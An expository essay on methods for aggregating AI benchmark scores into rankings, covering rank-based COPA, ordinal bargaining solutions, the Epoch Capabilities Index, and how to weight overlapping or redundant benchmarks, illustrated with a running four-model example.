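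Measures with natural units have the same problem. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to this number, the step from one version to the next would exceed all earlier progress in AI. Taking logarithms avoids that conclusion, and Lewis thinks the logarithms are closer to ordinary judgements of ability, but both scales fit the data equally well. Elo ratings convert into meaningful odds of winning, but those odds measure ability only where ability consists of beating opponents, as in chess.

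Lewis concedes that people can order certain differences as well as levels, and that capability is surely closer to linear in a typical index than in that index's 250th power. Lewis is also criticizing claims about the speed of AI progress, not the choice of a model. But the Nash rule compares ratios of gains and Kalai-Smorodinsky compares fractions of a range, so both need more than an ordering.

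A user with a definite purpose can partly avoid this problem, because choosing a model requires a scale of value to that user, not a scale of capability. An evaluator could build that scale with Nash's gambles, by asking the user which certain Maths score would be as good as a coin toss between a model that scores 0 and one that scores 28. An answer of 14 supports using the scores as marked, and an answer of 20 supports squaring them. These answers are far enough apart that many users would have an opinion, but a public leaderboard has no single user to ask.

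### Keeping only the order of the scores

COPA, the method that Javaloy and colleagues propose, avoids the question by discarding the sizes of the differences. For each objective $k$, it replaces a model's score with $u_k$, the share of models on the list that do better. A value of 0 is the best possible, and 0.18 puts the model in the top 18%. COPA then chooses the model with the smallest

$$\left(\sum_k (w_k u_k)^p\right)^{1/p},$$

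where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and $p$ is at least 1. At $p=1$ this is a weighted average rank. As $p$ grows without limit, it becomes the model's largest weighted rank, so only the weakest objective counts. With equal weights, that limiting case resembles the rank-based version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule that Binois and colleagues used to tune systems.

In that limiting case, if one objective has a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25, being in the top 25% on the first is worth as much as being in the top 75% on the second. The next table applies COPA to the four models with equal weights, which are left out because they would only scale each column.

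| Model | Quiz and Code, each | Maths | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.75 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A wins at $p=1$, D wins at $p=2$, and B and D tie when only the largest rank counts. Squaring the Maths gains changes nothing in the table. Ranks remove the scale, but the choice of $p$ still determines how far strength on one benchmark can make up for weakness on another.

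Ranking only four models gives a very coarse estimate of where each would rank in a wider population. For a model near the middle, the standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ with $n$ models, which is 25 percentage points for four models and about 1 point for the 2,148 on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The formula assumes that the models are independent draws, which is doubtful when many of them are modified versions of the same base model.

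Javaloy and colleagues used that leaderboard for their main test. With equal weight on the average score and CO2 emissions, COPA selected a model in the top fifth for both, unlike the two lopsided weighted sums described earlier. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), an older method for decisions with several criteria, also found a balanced model.

| Method | Base model | Average score | Position for score | CO2 | Position for CO2 |
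|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHP | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 | Top 7% | 0.62 kg | Top 21% |
| COPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | Top 17% | 0.60 kg | Top 18% |

Javaloy and colleagues object that AHP reached only a few of the Pareto-optimal models as they varied the importance of CO2. In this comparison, though, many users would prefer AHP's choice, which scores 19% higher with 3% more CO2. COPA ranks it lower because about 57 models fall within that 0.02 kg difference, and COPA measures the difference by the number of models rather than by weight.

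In a second test they used all seven objectives, splitting the weight not given to CO2 equally among the six benchmarks, and judged each model only by its largest weighted rank. As the weight on CO2 rose, the choice moved fairly evenly along the trade-off, from models near the top scorer, which emits 13 kg, to a GPT-2-based model that emits the least but averages only 6%. A small Phi model that emits 0.53 kg fell in between, in the top 10% for both emissions and average score. The even spacing is less impressive than it looks, because ranks are evenly spaced by construction.

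With $p=1$, varying the weights is much less useful. Javaloy and colleagues found that doing so selected almost only extreme options in an artificial problem with two conflicting objectives. When two objectives are exactly opposed, a model with rank $u$ on one has a rank of about $1-u$ on the other. The weighted average is a straight line in $u$, so its lowest point is at one end.

### When a relative measure hides four of five tasks

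COPA can also show how much a conclusion depends on the method used to combine the results. Javaloy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that compared 14 methods for training a shared network on five tasks. Given an image with two digits, the network identifies the left digit, identifies the right digit, classifies their product as odd or even, estimates their sum, and estimates the density of active pixels.

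The usual summary in this field is the average relative change from a reference, here a separate network for each task. But the reference network's error on pixel density was close to zero, and dividing by it turned tiny differences into very large ones. As a result, the average ranked the 14 methods exactly as pixel density alone would have. MGDA-UB, a faster variant of the egalitarian method MGDA, came third by this average and GradDrop came sixth, but every version of COPA tested put GradDrop first and MGDA-UB last.

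This is good evidence against the relative measure, since nobody intended four of the tasks to have no influence. It is weaker evidence that MGDA-UB is the worst method, because all versions of COPA start from the same ranks and so tend to agree. The researchers who ran the original experiment had noticed the problem and reported pixel density separately. The QM9 average in Navon and colleagues' experiments has a similar weakness.

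A second reanalysis, of methods for training image classifiers to work on unfamiliar kinds of images, is less convincing. Researchers usually compare these methods by average accuracy over several test domains. By that average, Mixup did worse than two other methods, but every version of COPA ranked it above both. Javaloy and colleagues explain that accuracy varies much less between methods in some domains than in others, so those domains have little effect on the average. But accuracy has the same unit in every domain, the correctly classified image, so someone who expects equal numbers of images from each domain has good reason to prefer the plain average.

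### What ranks discard

A gap of 0.02 kg and a gap of 2 kg look the same in ranks if the same number of models lie within each. Ranks also hide the jump in score that makes a model useful, such as a rise from 20% to 60% on a ten-step task. Javaloy and colleagues warn that ranks cannot show such sudden changes, and advise users to always check the original values before deciding.

One way to do this is to set limits on the original scale and use ranks only to choose among the options that meet them. One test that traded accuracy against fairness required a measure of unequal opportunity to stay below 0.02. Classifiers that broke this limit could not be chosen, but they stayed in the population used to compute ranks. Such a limit works like a baseline that excludes options but isn't used to measure gains.

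The distance between two models' ranks also depends on how many other models people release. Lewis imagines a company that could release either one much stronger model or a hundred models that improve towards it in small steps. The final model is the same in both cases, but progress measured in ranks would be a hundred times as large in the second.

### Bargaining with nothing but order

If only ranks can be trusted, a bargaining rule should use nothing else. Shapley's 1969 result shows that no such rule can keep Nash's other axioms when there are two players and a continuous set of options. Safra and Samet sketch the proof in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, and a simple case shows how it works.

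Suppose two players divide one unit, so the Pareto-optimal options are $(t, 1-t)$ and the baseline is (0, 0). Replace the first player's utility $u_1$ with $u_1^2$, and the second player's utility $u_2$ with $1-(1-u_2)^2$. Both changes preserve order. The option $(t, 1-t)$ becomes $(t^2, 1-t^2)$, which is on the same line, so the set of options and the baseline do not change. An ordinal rule must therefore select the same point as before, and that point must also equal the old one converted to the new scales. A Pareto-optimal point meets both requirements only if $t=t^2$, so $t$ is 0 or 1 and one player gets everything. An equal split fails because (½, ½) becomes (¼, ¾). The only other points that the conversion leaves unchanged are the baseline and the unattainable ideal point (1, 1).

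With three players, however, Shapley found an ordinal solution that is both symmetric and Pareto-optimal. Each step of the construction finds a point $p$ such that setting any one of its coordinates to the baseline value gives a Pareto-optimal option. That point then becomes the baseline for the next step. If three players divide one unit, the successive points give each of them ½, ¼, ⅜ and so on, approaching ⅓. Safra and Samet extend the method to more players, where there can be several such points at each step.

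*Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* (Kıbrıs, 2004) shows that no ordinal rule satisfies Nash's other three axioms. A weaker form of independence singles out the three-player construction, but that construction needs a continuous surface of Pareto-optimal options, which a leaderboard does not have.

Shapley's argument relies on changes of scale that move points along a continuous curve, so it fails on a finite list. Kıbrıs and Sertel (2006), in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives*, study an ordinal rule for such lists, which they call the Unanimity Compromise. Each of two players starts by accepting only their favourite option. If these differ, each player also accepts their second choice, then their third, until both accept some option. The rule therefore chooses the option whose worse rank from the two players is best.

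In the running example, Quiz and Code rank the models identically, so we can treat them as one player and Maths as the other. The Quiz and Code player accepts A, then D, then B, while the Maths player accepts C, then B, then D. At the third step, both players have accepted B and D, which also tie under COPA.

Kıbrıs and Sertel prove that for two players this is the only Pareto-optimal rule that treats the players alike, treats the options alike, satisfies a weaker form of Tanaka and Nagahisa's monotonicity axiom, and makes the same choice after certain changes in one player's ranking. The rule ignores the baseline and may select an option below it, so they also offer a version that removes such options first.

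Wilkie and Conley (2004) prove in *The Ordinal Egalitarian Solution for Finite Choice Sets* that, even on a finite domain, no rule combines Pareto optimality and independence with ordinal versions of Nash's invariance and symmetry axioms. The Unanimity Compromise violates independence. If we add a slightly worse copy of D, with scores of 80, 65 and 13, B's worst place drops from third to fourth while D's remains third. This breaks the tie in D's favor, although nobody would choose the copy.

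*Reason-Based Choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2009) uses the same rule to model one person torn between two criteria. Choosing a language model is closer to this than to a negotiation. The rule reproduces the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a similar but inferior one is available. Psychologists and economists usually count this effect as a departure from rational choice, which is a reason for caution when using the rule to give advice.

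### Estimating one ability from many scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps the sizes of score differences but converts them to a common scale. It belongs to item response theory, a set of statistical models that educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

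$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope controls how quickly the expected score changes around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with an ability of 150, the exponent on ARC-AGI is $-0.21 \times 4.6 = -0.97$, which gives an expected score of 72%.

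| Ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A 20-point rise on WeirdML and a 47-point rise on ARC-AGI each represent ten units of ability. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 units on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate ability from scores. If a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, the first score suggests an ability of about 150 and the second about 140. Keeping the difficulties and slopes fixed and minimising the squared errors in the two scores gives an ability of about 148.4. This is closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so a small change in ability changes its score more. The fit therefore weights benchmarks by how sharply they separate models, which may have little to do with how much a user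 cares about them.

Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, used least squares with a small penalty on extreme values. The current version is Bayesian and produces a range of plausible values for each ability, from which Epoch AI reports the average and a 90% interval. The noise can differ between benchmarks and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%.

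The fit uses only the scores that exist, so missing scores need no special treatment. The original dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models connect their benchmarks. The Nash product, by contrast, requires a score for every model on every benchmark. Scores close to 0% or 100% give little information about ability, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

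The gaps can still cause bias if they are not accidental. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that developers may report only their better results. It adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards to reduce this bias.

The formula leaves the zero and the unit of ability undetermined. Expected scores stay the same if 10 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI fixes both the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. The original paper instead gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. An affine rescaling converts one scale to the other.

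### Whether the estimated scale has real intervals

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the S-shaped curve in the formula determines which rises count as equal. On that curve, going from 50% to 88% takes nearly as much ability as going from 88% to 98%. On a straight line, the second step would take about a quarter as much ability as the first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100%, and as Lewis notes, the line and the curve fit the data almost equally well, with $R^2$ values of 0.864 and 0.868 for the two versions.

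Lewis grants that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, but sees a more serious weakness in the assumption that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own increasing curve, the data would determine only how the models rank in ability. Giving all the curves the same steepness would provide a well-defined unit, the log-odds of a correct answer, but this unit measures success at benchmark questions, not capability in general.

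The intervals may not always match people's impressions. The original fit put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the later step less impressive. The paper suggests that sparse data on the early models or the many releases in between could explain the mismatch. Lewis finds it unsurprising because nothing in the method ties its units to people's sense of improvement.

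This matters less for choosing among current models than for measuring progress, because a ranking depends only on the order of the abilities. But when a model's scores disagree, as in the case with 72% and 39%, the shape of the curve still affects its rank.

### One ability or several

The ECI rules out the trade-offs between expected scores that bargaining theory is meant to resolve. All slopes in its formula are positive, so a model with higher ability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. The running example does not fit this pattern, because the order on Maths is the reverse of the order on Quiz and Code. A single ability could explain one of these orders, but the fit would have to treat the other as noise. In bargaining theory, both orders count as real and the solution is a compromise between them, even if some of the disagreement is noise.

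Real benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Among 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median pairwise rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a benchmark's subject makes only a modest difference. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds one dominant dimension. "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models, is what remains after removing that dimension.

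The one-ability model's errors also have a pattern. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The paper calls this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model scored 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, its mathematics results would be those expected of a model that is stronger overall.

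High correlations between benchmarks across all models can hide differences that matter to a user. The correlations are high partly because strong models outscore weak ones on almost every benchmark. Someone choosing among the best few models has already excluded the weak ones, and the remaining models may differ mainly in what they specialise in.

The single dimension also depends on which benchmarks are in the set. Lewis points out that adding hard coding benchmarks tilts the index towards models that are good at coding. Progress on the ECI seems to have accelerated in 2024, about when reasoning models appeared, but many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning were introduced then too. The slopes of these new benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. Lewis suggests that the change in benchmarks could explain part of the acceleration,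 but accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive.

A 2026 extension of the index replaces the single ability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and performance on older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of people as test-takers, and their results are a strong reason to use more than one dimension. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can produce both patterns. In this model, a benchmark can draw on several abilities at once, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

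The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did, but the number and meaning of the abilities remain uncertain. Only about 6% of the possible scores were available. Without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people and that new releases tend to improve on old ones, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently. The ability based on older tests is especially doubtful for current models, because nobody had run the latest models on the benchmarks that define it most clearly.

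When a model has several estimated abilities instead of a single index, choosing between models again requires a rule for combining objectives, because one model may lead on scientific knowledge and trail on long tasks. The estimated abilities could serve as the players in a bargain, with fewer overlapping objectives than the original benchmarks. But the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices would then depend on the curve that sets the intervals on each ability's scale.

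## Weights and overlapping benchmarks

The symmetry axiom treats each benchmark as one player, so choosing the benchmarks also sets the weights. A list with four similar maths tests and one coding test gives maths about four times the influence of coding, even if nobody intended it.

If the list includes an exact copy of Maths, the Maths gain counts twice in the product, which is the same as doubling its exponent. The Nash choice moves from D to C, as in the earlier weighted example. In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) proved that, for two players, the weighted Nash rules are exactly those produced by replicating the players and then applying the ordinary Nash rule.

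| Times each benchmark appears (Quiz, Code, Maths) | Highest average | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | A | D | B |
| 1, 1, 2 | A and D tie | C | B |
| 1, 1, 3 | C and D tie | C | B |
| 3, 1, 2 | A | B | B |
| 5, 1, 1 | A | A | B |

Listing some benchmarks more than once can make any of the four models the Nash choice. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice is always B, because copying a benchmark does not change a model's smallest relative improvement. According to *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989), Kalai also noticed this. A copy can still affect Imai's version of the rule, which breaks ties with the second-smallest relative improvement, because a benchmark and its copy can supply both the smallest and the second-smallest.

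Copying a benchmark doesn't change which model the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks, but splitting one can. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) shows that the rule loses its immunity if a player can divide their utility between two agents in any way they like. Suppose the examiners report Maths as two 50-question tests, Algebra and Geometry. B's 20 marks are 16 for Algebra and 4 for Geometry, while the other models' marks divide evenly. B's relative improvement on Geometry is then 4 out of an attainable 14, or 0.29, and C wins with 0.57.

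The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule ignores copies, but it also lets a benchmark nobody cares about decide the result. Suppose someone adds a test of writing limericks, with a baseline of zero, on which A and C score 60, D scores 55 and B scores 30. B's smallest relative improvement falls from 0.71 to 0.50, and C wins again, while the Nash choice is still D. A noisy benchmark can also decide the result, as the example of a test close to guessing showed. An analyst can limit the effect of such benchmarks by dividing each relative improvement by a weight before taking the minimum, but then the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule needs weights as well.

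### Near-copies on real lists

Many evaluators list benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic skills. Two pairs of benchmarks ranked the models very similarly, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. Averaging each pair into a single benchmark moved 22 models by three or more places in the overall ranking. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing to locations in images, gained nine places because pointing now counted once instead of twice.

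Overlap also occurs inside a benchmark, where a subject with more questions gets more weight. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) removed questions from over-represented subjects in 19 benchmarks. Accuracy changed substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, but comparatively little on BoolQ.

Merging similar benchmarks can also change the result. Quiz and Code rank the four models identically, so an audit based on rank correlations would merge them. If their average replaces them, C's product is 40 × 28 = 1,120 and D's is 61 × 14 = 854, so the Nash choice changes to C. Economists call a similar effect among people the joint-bargaining paradox. In *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, Chae and Heidhues extend the Nash rule to coalitions and find that, in pure bargaining, players lose by joining together. A user who needs both question answering and programming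 could reasonably object to merging Quiz and Code. Navasardyan and Davtyan do not propose their merged ranking as the correct one.

A gentler approach keeps every benchmark and makes similar ones share weight. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, give benchmark $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the descriptions of benchmarks $i$ and $j$, and the similarity $k$ falls from 1 for identical descriptions towards 0 for unrelated ones. The sum includes the benchmark itself, so a benchmark with one exact copy gets half the weight it would have alone.

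The test used 148 benchmarks, 354 model configurations and a fitted ability scale much like the Epoch Capabilities Index. Adding four copies of one benchmark moved models in the ranking by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with shared weights. Sharing weights made no clear difference to how well the ranking predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit. The evidence therefore supports sharing weights to limit the effect of copies, but doesn't show that it measures ability better.

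The method also did worse than equal weights when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original had scores on the copies. Models moved an average of 0.76 places with shared weights and 0.68 with equal ones. With four copies, each entry gets a fifth of the weight, so a model with a score only on the original loses the other four fifths. Calculating the shares separately for each model, from the benchmarks it has scores on, reduced the average movement to 0.15 places.

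Overlapping benchmarks can still be worth keeping. In a simulation with a fixed total weight for each skill, Lin and Lin found that adding new measurements of a skill reduced the error in estimated ability, while adding copies of existing ones made no difference.

Suppose exact sharing is applied to a list with one isolated task and three nearly identical ones. The three together should get half the weight, the same as a single one of them would. If they are equally far apart, each gets a sixth by symmetry. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count almost as one task, so the third gets a quarter and they get an eighth each. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this remains true however similar all three are, so a tiny change to one task can make its weight jump. They therefore replace exact sharing with weights that change smoothly. Their method also requires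 the analyst to decide what counts as similar, by supplying the distances between tasks.

### What a developer gains by improving

Even with no overlap and equal exponents, a point on one benchmark can be worth more than a point on another. The logarithm of the Nash product is $\sum_i \log(x_i-d_i)$, and its derivative with respect to one score is

$$\frac{1}{x_i-d_i}.$$

A small improvement on a benchmark raises the logarithm of its gain in proportion to one over the present gain. The average score rises by $1/m$ of a point for each extra point on any of $m$ benchmarks. The smallest relative improvement rises only if the model improves on the benchmark where it has improved least, or on all such benchmarks if several tie.

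The middle columns below show how much one more point would raise each model's Nash product.

| Model | Quiz | Code | Maths | Weakest by relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7% | 1.4% | 10.0% | Maths |
| B | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | Code and Maths |
| C | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.6% | Code |
| D | 1.8% | 1.5% | 7.1% | Maths |

Under the Nash rule, a Maths point is worth six Quiz points to A's developer but less than one and a half to C's. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, B's developer gains nothing by improving Code or Maths alone. If the ceilings are the best listed scores, C's developer could win by raising C's Maths score above 35. This would not help C on Code, its weakest benchmark, but it would raise the Maths ceiling and lower B's relative improvement on Maths enough for C to win.

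Cost also affects what developers do. Suppose a developer starts at the baseline, and each unit of money buys 6 points on Quiz, 3 on Code or 1 on Maths. If these prices stay constant and the budget is too small to reach the maximum score on any benchmark, the best ways to spend it are as follows.

| Rule | Quiz | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash | 33% | 33% | 33% |
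| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 16% | 38% | 46% |

A developer who maximizes the average buys only the cheapest points. Under Nash, an equal split of the budget is best, because doubling the money spent on a benchmark doubles its gain whatever the price. With unequal exponents, each benchmark's share of the budget equals its exponent, which gives the exponents a fairly concrete meaning. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the developer has to raise all three relative improvements together, so it spends the most where improvement is hardest. That could be wasteful if a benchmark is nearly impossible to improve.

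Even with equal weights, a benchmark with widely spread scores can have more influence on a ranking by averages, because it separates models more. *Step 5*, a set of slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), notes that equal weight does not mean equal contribution. In its example, the European Skills Index, three equal weights become 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 after adjustment.

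### Weights that allow for developers' responses

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out which weights a designer should publish if developers will respond to them. Their model applies to individual test questions, but the algebra is the same for whole benchmarks. The designer publishes a sum of the scores weighted by $v$. The developer chooses efforts $a$, such as buying more training data. These efforts produce scores $Aa$ plus noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Effort costs $\tfrac12 a^\top Ca$, and $r$ measures how much the developer dislikes risk.

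The developer's best response is $a=C^{-1}A^\top v$. This produces expected scores of $Mv$, where $M=AC^{-1}A^\top$ measures how easily effort improves the scores. If society values the scores with weights $w$, and the designer counts the developer's costs and risk as losses, the best published weights are

$$v^*=(M+r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw.$$

For a single score with value $w$, improvability $x$ and noise variance $s$, the weight is $v^*=wx/(x+rs)$. When $r=1$, two unrelated scores with a value of 1, a noise variance of 1 and improvabilities of 4 and 1 get weights of 0.8 and 0.5. Without noise, $v^*$ equals $w$, however hard the score is to improve. The formula therefore needs a value judgement as input, which it can adjust for difficulty and noise.

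Haupt and colleagues estimated the three ingredients for OLMES, a standard collection of questions from benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. For value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to automate and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model matched each question to types of work. For each of the 52 maths questions in this comparison, at least one general-knowledge question scored higher on both the automation and assistance measures.

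The cost comparison used versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve results on half of the questions, at a median cost of $8,500. More pretraining was the cheapest for only 14%, at a median of $250,000. The noise comparison used eight training runs of a smaller model that differed only in random seed. After adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag had about three times the noise of MMLU.

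They conclude that a plain average steers developers towards questions that fine-tuning can improve, and that weights that account for incentives would reduce this distortion. But their formula gives more weight to questions on which performance is easier to improve, other things being equal, so it would increase the distortion unless society values the harder-to-improve questions more. They do not calculate a final set of weights. The maths result depends on using workers' wishes as the measure of value, which, as they acknowledge, leaves out consumers, scientific users and safety; a research laboratory would start from a different $w$.

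### Weights from the tasks in an occupation

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six indexes for particular fields. Each index weights skills by how often they appear in real tasks in its field. If a benchmark enters an index more than once, the table gives the sum of its weights.

| Index | AA-Omniscience | AA-Briefcase | AutomationBench-AA | HLE-Diamond | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
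| Finance and accounting | 40% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Strategy and operations | 30% | 30% | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| Legal | 45% | 25% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Healthcare and medical | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Engineering | 30% | 15% | 0% | 20% | 35% |
| Economics | 30% | 30% | 0% | 25% | 15% |

AutomationBench-AA, which tests workflows across business software, counts seven times as much in strategy and operations as in law. A single general ranking does not show this difference.

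Most of the indexes count AA-Omniscience twice, once for knowledge and once for not making things up. This differs from listing a benchmark twice, because a model that always guesses could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

As with a known mix of queries, task frequencies make good weights for an average if every task matters equally. But a rare task can matter more than a common one. The legal index gives a weight of 15% to avoiding invented cases and statutes. That is hard to interpret as a frequency, because lawyers need to avoid them in all their work. The weight looks more like a judgement about how much harm a fabricated citation could do, and probably a sensible one.

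### Weights from patterns in the scores

Psychologists often combine test results with factor analysis, which estimates a hidden ability from many scores. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, applied it to 1,543 models and the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard's second version. Federiakin converted each score to log-odds and modeled it as a constant for the benchmark, plus the benchmark's loading times the model's ability, plus a residual. The estimated ability is then a weighted sum of the converted scores. If the residuals are uncorrelated, a benchmark's weight is proportional to its loading divided by its residual variance.

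The next table applies this formula to Federiakin's standardised estimates for scores corrected for guessing. It ignores some small correlations between the residuals.

| Benchmark | Loading | Residual variance | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 0.970 | 0.059 | 54% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.954 | 0.090 | 35% |
| GPQA | 0.634 | 0.598 | 3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.595 | 0.646 | 3% |
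| MATH | 0.568 | 0.677 | 3% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 0.521 | 0.729 | 2% |

The factor scores penalised weak models more heavily than plain averages did. The reliability of the factor scores was 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Federiakin considers too low for high-stakes decisions. On the leaderboard's first version, the top models stayed at the top, while the ranks of those in the middle could change considerably. However, the statistical model fitted that version poorly.

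Another method, "benefit of the doubt" scoring, gives each competitor the weights that maximise its score, provided that no competitor would score above 1 with those weights. Wong and colleagues applied it to 39 organisations. Seven got a perfect score, several of them with nearly all the weight on one measure. In the running example, all four models would score 1, because each has the highest weighted sum for some set of weights.

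### Keeping a representative part of the list

Evaluators often shorten a list of benchmarks to save money, which gives the omitted benchmarks a weight of zero. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) defines two ways in which a short list can represent a long one. The first, positional representation, prevents under-representation. With a group size of 10, a model that comes first on 23 of 100 benchmarks must come first on at least two in the short list. The same rule applies to finishing in the top two, the top three and so on.

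The second, positional proportionality, also prevents over-representation. For every model and every $r$, the share of benchmarks that rank the model in the top $r$ places must differ by at most $\epsilon$ between the two lists. A model's average score under any rule that gives points for places, such as the Borda count, then also changes by at most $\epsilon$.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that a list of at most $\log(2m)/\epsilon^2$ benchmarks can always achieve this for $m$ models. With 120 models and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the bound is about 550, which doesn't help because they studied only 141 BIG-bench benchmarks. But an exact search found lists that were both shorter and more proportional than the official BIG-bench Lite, which has 24 benchmarks. The same was true for HELM, another collection of language model tests, and for measures of hospital quality.

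These guarantees concern only ranks. Quiz and Code rank the four models identically, but dropping Code and keeping only Quiz and Maths changes the Nash choice from D to C. A representative short list also inherits any imbalance in the long one, which Procaccia and colleagues state as a limitation. If half of the long list tests maths, the short list will lean towards maths too.

Other methods reduce overlap deliberately. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) judges a short list of benchmarks by how well their scores predict scores on the rest. Navasardyan and Davtyan add one benchmark at a time. They score each candidate by multiplying how widely the models' results on it are spread by the share of its variance that the benchmarks already chosen cannot explain. Four of their 12 benchmarks retained 78.5% of the total on this measure.

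### Whether data can replace a judgement

Weights calculated from scores are harder to tailor to a favourite model than weights that someone picks. But correlations between benchmarks measure how much the benchmarks overlap, not how important they are, and different calculations can lead to opposite conclusions from the same leaderboard. Factor analysis gives BBH and MMLU-Pro nearly 90% of the weight because their scores closely follow the pattern shared across the benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026), which studied 4,576 models, treats that agreement as redundancy. It estimates that the six benchmarks provide only about 1.7 independent signals, and that removing MMLU-Pro changes this figure by less than 0.02. It calls IFEval irreplaceable, though factor analysis gives IFEval only about 3% of the weight.

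Both calculations could be correct. BBH is a good indicator of what the benchmarks have in common, and IFEval adds the most new information. But a user can't determine from either fact how much instruction following matters.

Distinctiveness can also be a sign of poor measurement. A benchmark with random scores would be unrelated to all the others, so a method based only on correlations would treat it as highly distinctive. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that noise could explain why some of their benchmarks are hard to predict from the rest. Redundancy may not last, because two benchmarks that agree today can diverge once developers start training for one of them.

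It therefore seems better to state how much each purpose matters and use data for narrower jobs, such as giving less weight to noisy benchmarks or dividing a purpose's weight among several tests of it. For example, if Maths appears twice, giving each copy an exponent of one half makes D the Nash choice again.

Stated weights can also be manipulated, but an evaluator can publish the winner for a range of weights. The next table lists the winners under the Nash rule, with the remaining weight split equally between Quiz and Code.

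| Maths' share of the total weight | Nash choice |
|---|---|
| Below 16% | A |
| 16% to 35% | D |
| 35% to 40% | B |
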